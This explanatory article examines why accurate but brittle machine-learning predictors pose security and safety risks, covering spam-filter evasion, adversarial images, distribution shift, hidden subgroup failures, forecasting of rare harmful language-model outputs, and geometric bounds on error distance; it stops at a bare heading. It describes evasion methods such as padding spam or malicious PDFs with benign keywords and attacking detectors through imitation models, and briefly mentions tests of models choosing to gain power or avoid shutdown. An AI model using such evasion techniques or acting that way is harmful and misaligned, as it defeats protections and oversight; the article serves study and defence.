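# Why accurate but brittle machine-learning predictions create security and safety risks

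## What accurate but brittle means, and how it leads to risk

In machine learning, a predictor is a learned system that maps an input to an answer, such as a label, a score or an action. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples. The developers then test the predictor on examples they held back from training. Some predictors are accurate but brittle, meaning that they do extremely well on this test but fail on inputs that differ from ordinary ones only in ways no person would think relevant.

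An email spam filter has all the parts. Suppose a provider gathers 10,000 messages that its users have marked as spam or legitimate, trains a filter on 9,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. If the filter sorts 980 of those correctly, it scores 98%. The provider cares about that number because the 1,000 messages stand in for a much larger population, roughly the mail that these users receive. That population is the test distribution. The share of it that the predictor gets right is the average accuracy, which the test score estimates. With $f$ for the predictor and $D$ for the test distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct answer $y$, average accuracy is

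$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y].$$

The weakness is easy to see in naive Bayes, a simple method that worked well in early spam filters. Training gives each word a number, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to insert "non-spam" words and to break up telltale ones with stray punctuation, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification*. Suppose an advertisement scores three points above the threshold, and words like "minutes" and "agenda" score minus half a point each. Adding seven such words to the end of the message brings its score below the threshold, while the reader still sees the same advertisement with some clutter below it.

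A predictor like this is brittle, meaning that it is right on ordinary inputs but wrong on inputs that differ from them in ways that should not matter to the task. A perturbation is a change that leaves the correct answer the same, such as adding the seven extra words. The predictor's error set is all the possible inputs it gets wrong. This includes the padded advertisement, even if the 1,000 test messages contained nothing like it.

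### The pig and the airliner

The best-known illustration comes from *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter at NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference. They showed a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. They then added a pattern that looks like television static, multiplied by 0.005. The picture looked the same to the eye, but the classifier now labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

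The slide carries a warning that the noise is "NOT random". Someone calculated it, and the calculation is close kin to training. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the predictor's answer gets further from the correct one. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put the two procedures side by side. Training holds the examples fixed and looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss small:

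$$\min_\theta \ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y).$$

The attack holds the parameters fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make. Often every pixel may change, but only by a tiny amount. In both cases, the same calculus shows whether to raise or lower each number. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the predictor err.

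*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows that calculated changes to an image can cause far more errors than larger random ones. The experiment used two small neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. Calculated changes averaging about 0.06, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced both networks' accuracy on their training images from 100% to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, so a developer who tested the networks only with such noise would have found nothing wrong. Researchers therefore measure two kinds of robustness separately. Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs altered at random, such as by noise or blur. Adversarial robustness is the share of inputs on which the model makes no error under any change within a stated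 distance or allowed set.

### Where the idea comes from

The study of these failures began with spam, about a decade before it reached deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many papers date its start to 2014, when they place the founding work in 2004, with a paper by Dalvi and colleagues. That paper treated filtering as a game in which every change to a message has some drawback for the spammer. The spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total drawback that get the message through, and makes them only if the gain is greater. Lowd and Meek soon followed with further attacks on spam filters. In 2013 two groups extended the attacks to more powerful predictors. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used calculated changes to make a handwritten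 "3" register as a "7" and to get malicious PDF files past learned detectors. Szegedy and colleagues used such changes to fool deep networks for image recognition, reported success with every sample they tried, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

The 2018 tutorial summarized this work as showing that machine-learning predictions are "(mostly) accurate but brittle", and gave three reasons to care: security, safety and alignment. For security, Mądry and Kolter pointed to voice commands that people cannot understand and glasses that fool face recognition. A related lecture, Mądry's *Machine Learning: A Security Perspective*, links safety to changes in the environment, using self-driving cars as the example, and describes alignment as the worry that machine learning works differently from what people expect. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon twelve years after the first demonstrations;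 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in a common type of image network.

### What brittleness is not

Brittleness is different from inaccuracy, and a predictor can have either one without the other. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digit classifiers, accuracy was a poor guide to how large a change in the images a classifier could withstand. A simple linear classifier got 20% of test images wrong, and reducing its accuracy to zero took an average change of 0.14. A small neural network got only 1.64% wrong, but a change less than half as large, 0.058, was enough to do the same. The more accurate classifier was not always the more brittle one. Another network, with 1.9% error, required a change of 0.086, while a linear classifier with 7.4% error required only 0.062.

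Overfitting is a more serious candidate, but a predictor can be brittle without showing the usual sign of overfitting, a large gap between its scores on training examples and on new ones. A predictor overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples. For example, a spam filter that had memorised the senders in its training mail might score 100% on that mail and 80% on new messages. By contrast, the network with 1.64% test error had 0% training error, and Mądry and Kolter also show only a small gap for an image classifier under standard training.

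Szegedy and colleagues also provide more direct evidence. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They computed adversarial changes against one network, enlarged them to size 0.1 and fed the altered images to the other, which got 43% wrong. Random noise of that size produced 2.7% errors. At their original, smaller size, the adversarial changes produced 5.9% errors in the other network, so much of each adversarial example does seem specific to the network it was computed against. But it is hard to explain errors shared by two networks as quirks of one training set when the networks had no training images in common. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) also rejected overfitting as the main cause and proposed that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

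Brittleness is also different from poor calibration, which is a mismatch between a predictor's confidence and its success rate. A filter that attaches 99% confidence to all its verdicts but is right 90% of the time is poorly calibrated. Its makers can fix that by lowering the stated confidence to 90%, without changing any verdict. The same fix would still leave the doctored pig classified as an airliner, only with less confidence. Good calibration on the test distribution doesn't rule out brittleness either, because calibration is an average. Answers given at 99% confidence can be right 99% of the time on a set of ordinary photographs that doesn't include the doctored pig. In practice, the two faults make each other worse. If an operator sends only low-confidence cases to a person, a wrong answer given at 99% confidence won't be among them.

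### The argument from brittleness to harm

None of this yet amounts to a risk. A misread pig harms nobody. The argument that brittle predictors create security and safety risks needs four premises:

1. Average accuracy constrains only the average over inputs like the test inputs.
2. A predictor with a high score can be wrong on inputs that differ from ordinary ones in ways that should not matter.
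3. Such inputs arrive in use, because an attacker picks them or because conditions change and uses are many.
4. The system acts on the wrong answer and nothing stops the harm.

If all four hold for a system in a particular setting, the system can score highly on tests and still cause serious harm, and anyone who relies on the score alone will miss the danger. This does not mean that every accurate predictor is dangerous or that a high score is worthless.

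Biggio and colleagues trained PDF malware detectors that were accurate but easy to evade. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and trained the detectors on how often certain keywords occur in a file's internal structure. The detectors were right almost every time on unaltered test files. The researchers then altered the malicious files, but only by adding objects, because adding an object to a PDF is easy while removing one tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The researchers found the keyword that counted most strongly towards "harmless", added it until its count reached a cap, and moved on to the next, leaving the malicious content in the file.

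That covers premises 1 and 2. The detector's almost perfect score was accurate for files like the ones in the test, but it did not guarantee anything about how the detector would classify a malicious file with seven superfluous keywords. Biggio and colleagues concluded that, in general, ordinary performance tests are not suited to measuring security. The phrase "should not matter" in premise 2 is open to objection because it applies a human standard. A later slide deck, Mądry's *Machine Learning: A Robustness Perspective*, illustrates this by relabelling pictures of dogs and cats "tap" and "toc". Training rewards the use of any pattern that separates the taps from the tocs, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. This fairly describes where brittleness comes from, but it does little to weaken the premise, since people who rely on a malware detector need it to track malware, whatever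 else happens to correlate with the label.

Premise 3 concerns the world outside the laboratory. A critic can accept premises 1 and 2 and still ask whether the failing inputs ever come up there. Malware authors have an obvious motive to alter their files, whereas it is not obvious who would alter an image of a pig so that a classifier labels it an airliner. Malware authors also may not need to see inside the detector. Biggio and colleagues gave a simulated attacker just 100 sample files and the detector's verdicts on them. The attacker trained an imitation of the detector on these and used it to work out which changes to make. This attack succeeded only slightly less often than one that used the detector's own parameters.

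The experiment did not test premise 4, because no one opened the files on a real machine. The harm from an error depends largely on the system around the predictor. An advertisement that gets past a spam filter is deleted by the reader. If a malware detector misses a malicious file, a second scanner may catch it, the computer may refuse to run it, or nothing may stop it.

### An attacker searches, an accident needs only exposure

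The security and safety arguments can share premises 1, 2 and 4 almost word for word. They differ mainly in premise 3, which describes how the failing input arrives.

Suppose that one legitimate message in a million contains, by chance, a combination of words that a filter mistakes for spam. A filter that sorts a thousand messages a day will meet such a message about once in three years, while one that sorts ten million a day will meet ten of them daily. High volume alone makes these mistakes frequent, without anyone intending to cause them. They can also become more frequent without any growth in use, through distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and the test distribution. *“In vivo” spam filtering* argues that a filter on a live mail account has to cope with this shift routinely, because the mix of messages it receives is skewed and keeps changing.

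The one-in-a-million error rate offers little protection against attackers, because they search for errors instead of drawing inputs at random. Spammers can try variations of a message, or compute them, until one works, and then send it a million times. Whether an error is exploitable depends on how much effort it takes to find and how much the attacker gains from it.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues also argued that existing methods for data that drift over time do not handle spammers, because those methods account for changes in the data but not for changes that depend on the predictor. Spam changes in response to the filter, unlike fog on a road, which does not get thicker when a car's vision system handles it badly. When the provider retrains the filter to catch padded messages, an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, starts looking for whatever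 the new filter gets wrong.

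## What a high accuracy score establishes

The spam filter scored 98% on 1,000 test messages. If those messages are a random sample of the users' mail, we can say with 95% confidence that the filter's accuracy on all such mail is between about 97% and 99%. Premise 1 is compatible with this, because it concerns only what that average does not measure.

Average accuracy can also be written as an expectation, which is an average in which each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up:

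$$A_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The test score is the same average over a test set $S$:

$$A_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The two formulas have four limitations. $D$ is a single distribution, and the result may not hold on another. The expectation averages over errors regardless of whom they affect, so they could all affect the same few people. Every error counts the same, whether it wastes a minute or kills someone. $S$ is finite, so it probably contains no example of a failure much rarer than one in $|S|$.

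### Collecting the test set again

Building the same test a second time is about the mildest change of distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was then a standard test for image classifiers. They took photographs from about the same years on Flickr, the site the original team had used, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to follow the original labelling instructions. From these candidates they drew 10,000 test images. If the new images had come from the old distribution, each classifier should have scored within about a percentage point of its old result. Instead, the classifiers lost 11 to 14 points, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

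Chance cannot explain a drop of that size with 10,000 images. The new images seem to have been slightly harder than the old ones, although Recht and colleagues had worked hard to match the two sets. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, the original accuracies came back almost exactly. Reuse of the old test images seems a less likely cause. Researchers had compared models on those images for years and may have kept design choices that happened to suit them, but in that case the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already found drops of 4 to 10 points on a smaller image collection in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), where they called current accuracy numbers "brittle".

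Much of the new images' extra difficulty came from a noisy measurement. To match the new images to the old ones, Recht and colleagues had used the share of workers who agreed with each photograph's label, which is noisy with only about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins will look two-headed until they are flipped again. Similarly, some of the new photographs had received high agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

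This reply explains most of the drop in accuracy, but it should not reassure anyone who relies on a score. A careful team had tried to prevent differences in labeller agreement but missed one of under five points, which was enough to lower the classifiers' accuracy by about eight points.

A held-out test can also share a flaw with the training data, because both usually come from one pool. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an audit of a pool of eye photographs in seven categories. Every photograph of diabetic eye disease was 1,024 pixels wide, and those in the other six categories came from collections at 512 pixels. A rule based only on width could correctly separate diabetic eye disease from the rest for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A held-out score from that pool could not have revealed whether a classifier relied on width, though the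 audit does not prove that any did.

Benchmark questions for language models are usually tidier than what people type. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, split words and similar noise to widely used benchmarks. People and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed for the answer. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging of several word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may understate its ability. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score by only about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A single type of change altered the ranking of six models with public parameters in 63% of cases. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random wording changes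 lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested. GPT-5-nano had a relative drop of 6.87%, and the drop for one of the other models was not statistically significant.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out whole kinds of input, such as questions with no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 grade-school maths problems into 4,473 tests, some of which had an impossible premise. All four models did poorly on those, calculating an answer when they should have pointed out the impossibility. A model's accuracy on the answerable problems does not show whether it will fail in this way.

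### Where the errors fall and what they cost

Even if the distribution never changes, the average can hide a group for which the predictor hardly works. Suppose a filter fails on half the messages in a group that makes up 1% of all mail, and on 0.1% of everything else. Its error rate is

$$0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.001=0.00599,$$

so its accuracy is 99.4%. A filter that fails on 0.6% of every kind of message has the same score. Most users would be better off with the first filter, which makes a sixth as many errors on their mail. But if the 1% is the correspondence of one law firm, that firm gets half its messages sorted wrongly, and about five in six of all the filter's errors are in its mail. A test of 1,000 messages would contain about ten of the firm's, with about five failures among them. The developer would have to notice what those five had in common.

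*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found groups like this in hospital data. One classifier in the study, built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and saw that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

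In the test set, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The patients without a drain are the ones who need the classifier, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The same study examined a hip-fracture classifier that caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. The difference was statistically significant, despite the small number of subtle fractures.

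Not every weak group matters. In a third collection, of X-rays of limbs, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to hurt anyone, because such disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. One can build judgements like that into the measure by replacing "right or wrong" with a cost $c$ for each answer:

$$\text{expected cost}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[c(x,y,f(x))\big].$$

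Accuracy counts all errors equally, however harmful they are. Weighting errors by harm requires someone to judge how serious each one is. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) made a similar judgement for 200 clinical questions, labelling the answer options by how dangerous they would be to choose. About a third of the 865 options were labelled high-risk errors and about a tenth unsafe. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on which wrong options they choose. Across 34 models, the study found that safety and accuracy diverged as the conditions of use changed.

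How much harm each kind of error does matters even when the developer counts only failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested several language models repeatedly on the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs. Gemma produced almost no gibberish, but 14.14% of its outputs were labeled as not refusing. A single failure rate would count a garbled reply and a dangerous one the same.

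### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose now that a predictor passes 10,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, and the tests are independent draws from the distribution it will meet in use, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

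At a million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests with no failures and a reliable way to judge every answer. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a vehicle is safe by counting the miles it has driven.

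Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get an acceptable answer 999 times and an unacceptable one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A test that takes one answer per query will miss nearly all of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

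### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to estimate the risk of failures that have not yet happened. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only that a query passed, whereas the elicitation probability also captures how near it came to failing. If a deployed model gives one answer to each of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

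$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The largest of these probabilities often account for most of the risk. If ten of a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in ten and the rest each have a probability of one in a billion, the ten will produce one failure on average, and the other 999,990 together will produce about 0.001. A test with 1,000 of these queries, chosen at random, has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. But Jones and colleagues also found cases where no single query was especially risky and many small probabilities added up to a high total risk.

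So the developer needs to know how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises but spreads out the very small values. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of a few standard shapes. For the shape they assume, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, with $a$ negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the worst one should sit near the score that only a share $1/n$ of queries exceed:

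$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

In an invented example, one query in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to 1.1%. If the trend continues in a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 6.6% at 10,000 queries and 19% at 100,000, although no query in the test came near either probability.

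The main experiments used requests for dangerous technical information on 19 subjects, and others used multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being switched off. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query came that close 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These forecasts are a crude guide for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but they are much better than assuming the failure rate is zero because a test found no failures.

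Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but is only a proxy for harmful answers in general. Angell and colleagues criticise this reliance on hand-made proxies and estimate the probability of harm more directly. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, sample from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe version. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by orders of magnitude.

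Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they generated one large batch of queries for each subject and divided it into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, and that people may use it in new settings. Their method accounts for deployment involving more queries than the test, but not for it involving different kinds of queries.

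### Would a larger and more varied test set solve the problem?

A larger or more varied test set can close some of these gaps. More random inputs shrink the sampling error, though halving it takes four times as many. Variety helps more. A developer who knows that users make typos can put typos in the test, and one who knows about chest drains can compute a separate score for X-rays without them. Knowing about a group also makes it easier to collect enough examples. Getting 1,000 examples from a group that makes up 1% of inputs takes about 100,000 random draws, but a developer who knows about the group can collect the 1,000 directly. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks developers to mark out relevant subsets within the test set, by patient, medical characteristics and scanning equipment, and describes evaluation on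 these subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the American medical regulator.

Extra test inputs add less evidence when they resemble one another. One heart scan yields many images of the same patient, so ten thousand images from fifty patients are closer to fifty tests than to ten thousand. If a developer assigns images to training and test sets at random, images of the same patients appear in both. *More slices, less truth* reports that studies that split their data this way usually have accuracies above 95%, while those that test on new patients get 60% to 90%.

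Groups that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding them. Experts can list subgroups in advance, but will leave out those they don't know about. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may miss a rare and dangerous one. A program can cluster the cases by how the network represents them and look for clusters with many errors. That worked for the drains, which were present in 84% of cases in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one. It found almost nothing on the limb X-rays.

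This remains a problem seven years later. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have about their patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures come from properties of the image signal that do not appear in clinical records. It also explains that clustering can miss these failures because training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so the cases that differ in this way may not form a cluster.

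A larger test set is also a poor way to check for very rare failures, because the number of tests needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure is. Forecasts that extrapolate from the tail of the distribution need far fewer queries, but they assume that the tail keeps its shape and that future queries resemble current ones.

No test set can include inputs that do not exist yet. Hospitals adopt new treatments that leave new marks on X-rays, so a list of subgroups that was complete last year can become outdated. No amount of a provider's old email can represent the messages that spammers will write to beat the current filter.

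## How rare errors can lie close to ordinary inputs

A test score measures how often a predictor errs, but not how far an ordinary input is from the nearest error. Premise 2 requires errors to be rare, yet close enough that a change that should not matter can turn an ordinary input into one. This can happen much more easily in a space with thousands of dimensions than on a two-dimensional map. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in such a space, given by 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

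Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, $E$. Let $p$ be the distribution of ordinary images and $q$ the distribution of images with some random alteration, such as noise. Corruption robustness is then the chance that an altered image falls outside $E$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim q}[x\notin E].$$

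Adversarial robustness is the chance that an ordinary image is further than some bound $\epsilon$ from it:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon],$$

where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Both definitions assume that the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Corruption robustness depends on what fraction of noisy inputs fall in the error set (loosely, its volume), while adversarial robustness depends on how close the error set is to ordinary inputs. An error set with a small volume can still be close to almost every input, just as the streets of a town cover little of its area but run within a few metres of almost every house.

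The same contrast appears in the loss. Ordinary training tries to make its average small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{loss}(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Someone who cares about nearby errors would look at the average of the worst loss over all the allowed changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\text{loss}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The average loss can be tiny while this second quantity is large, because the maximum needs only one bad change per input.

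### From errors in noise to the nearest error

For a linear predictor, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. Like the naive Bayes spam filter, it compares a weighted total with a threshold. The boundary between its two answers is flat, so for a correctly classified image $x_0$, the error set is the half-space on the far side of the boundary. The distance from $x_0$ to the boundary is $d$.

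Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts each of the $n$ numbers by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is itself a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. If $Z$ is a draw from the standard bell curve and $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that $Z$ is below $t$, the error rate in noise is

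$$\mu=\Pr[\sigma Z>d]=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for any error rate below a half.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer. Its squared length is the sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 5.54 for an image of 3,072 numbers. So 99 in 100 random changes of that length do no harm, but a well-chosen change one twenty-fourth as long causes an error. Spread evenly over the image, the shorter change moves each number by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

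The nearest error seems surprisingly close because the input has so many dimensions. In three dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, so that distance would not be surprising. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the length of a random change is in directions that don't affect the answer, while a calculated change is entirely in the one direction that does.

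This also helps explain the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which smaller calculated changes always caused errors but random noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ caused none. A change of 0.058 per pixel across 784 pixels has a length of about 1.6. If a linear predictor had its boundary 1.6 away, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ would push an image across it less than once in $10^{58}$ tries. The networks were not linear, so this number is only an illustration.

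One might hope to push the nearest error away by making the predictor more accurate in noise. The formula shows how little that achieves:

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.56 |

Cutting the error rate a million-fold moves the nearest error only 2.4 times further away, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that a small step outwards accounts for a huge drop in the error rate. Ford and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, even with very heavy noise ($\sigma=0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error was more than a distance of 5 away. Changes smaller than that are almost invisible on those images.

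### A bound for error sets of any shape

Neural networks are not linear, so their error sets can have more complicated shapes than a half-space. But for noisy images, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no shape can keep the errors further away than a half-space with the same error rate.

The oldest isoperimetric result concerns fences. Of all the fields with a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Of all the error sets that contain a given share of the noisy images, a half-space has the smallest share of noisy images within any given distance of it. Any other shape brings at least as many of them close to an error. In symbols, if $q$ is the distribution of noisy copies of one image and $\mu$ is the share of them in $E$, then

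$$\Pr_{x\sim q}[d(x,E)\le\epsilon]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when $\epsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So for any error rate below a half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error, written $\epsilon^*$, satisfies

$$\epsilon^*\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. If any predictor at all gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of those copies are within 0.23 of an error.

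The bound applies to the median noisy image, not the clean one. A predictor could be right on everything within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong on everything further away. The lengths of the noise vectors cluster tightly around 5.54, and only about 1% exceed 5.71. The median noisy copy would then be about 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the theorem, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. No theorem about noise rules out such a predictor, so experiments are needed to find out whether real predictors have errors close to clean images.

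### How closely image models follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested models for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used a calculated attack to search for the error nearest to the clean image. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the half-space prediction. Because the search can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than they measured.

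The formula predicts the scale of the distance better than its exact value. When noise of typical length 31 was added to a panda photograph, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

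The comparison with the isoperimetric bound started from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five models, the median distance from these noisy images to an error was already close to the maximum the bound allows at the model's error rate. To move errors further from noisy images, a developer would therefore have to lower the model's error rate in noise.

Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise ($\sigma=0.15$), and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Such errors are spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma=0.1$, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 when noise was added.

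Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training examples, moved errors further away on CIFAR-10. For noisy images, most of this increase in distance came from a lower error rate in noise, as expected from the theory. But the adversarially trained model got only 55% of images right when their contrast was severely altered, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. Straight-line distance is only one measure of how much an image has changed, and a predictor can improve on it while getting worse at handling other changes that should not matter.

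Testing with noise can also expose defences that don't work. Some published defences had appeared to succeed only because they hid the information an attacker needs to calculate a change to an image. Ford and colleagues tested several of these in Gaussian noise and found no improvement. The same test would have given the inventors good reason to doubt their defences, and it takes much less computation than searching for the worst change to every image.

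Errors in noise and errors near clean images usually go together in these experiments, but one adversarially trained model for handwritten digits was an exception. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes. This made it more robust to such changes than an ordinarily trained model, but its accuracy in noise with $\sigma=0.3$ was lower, at 78.2% compared with 96.9%.

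### Two spheres

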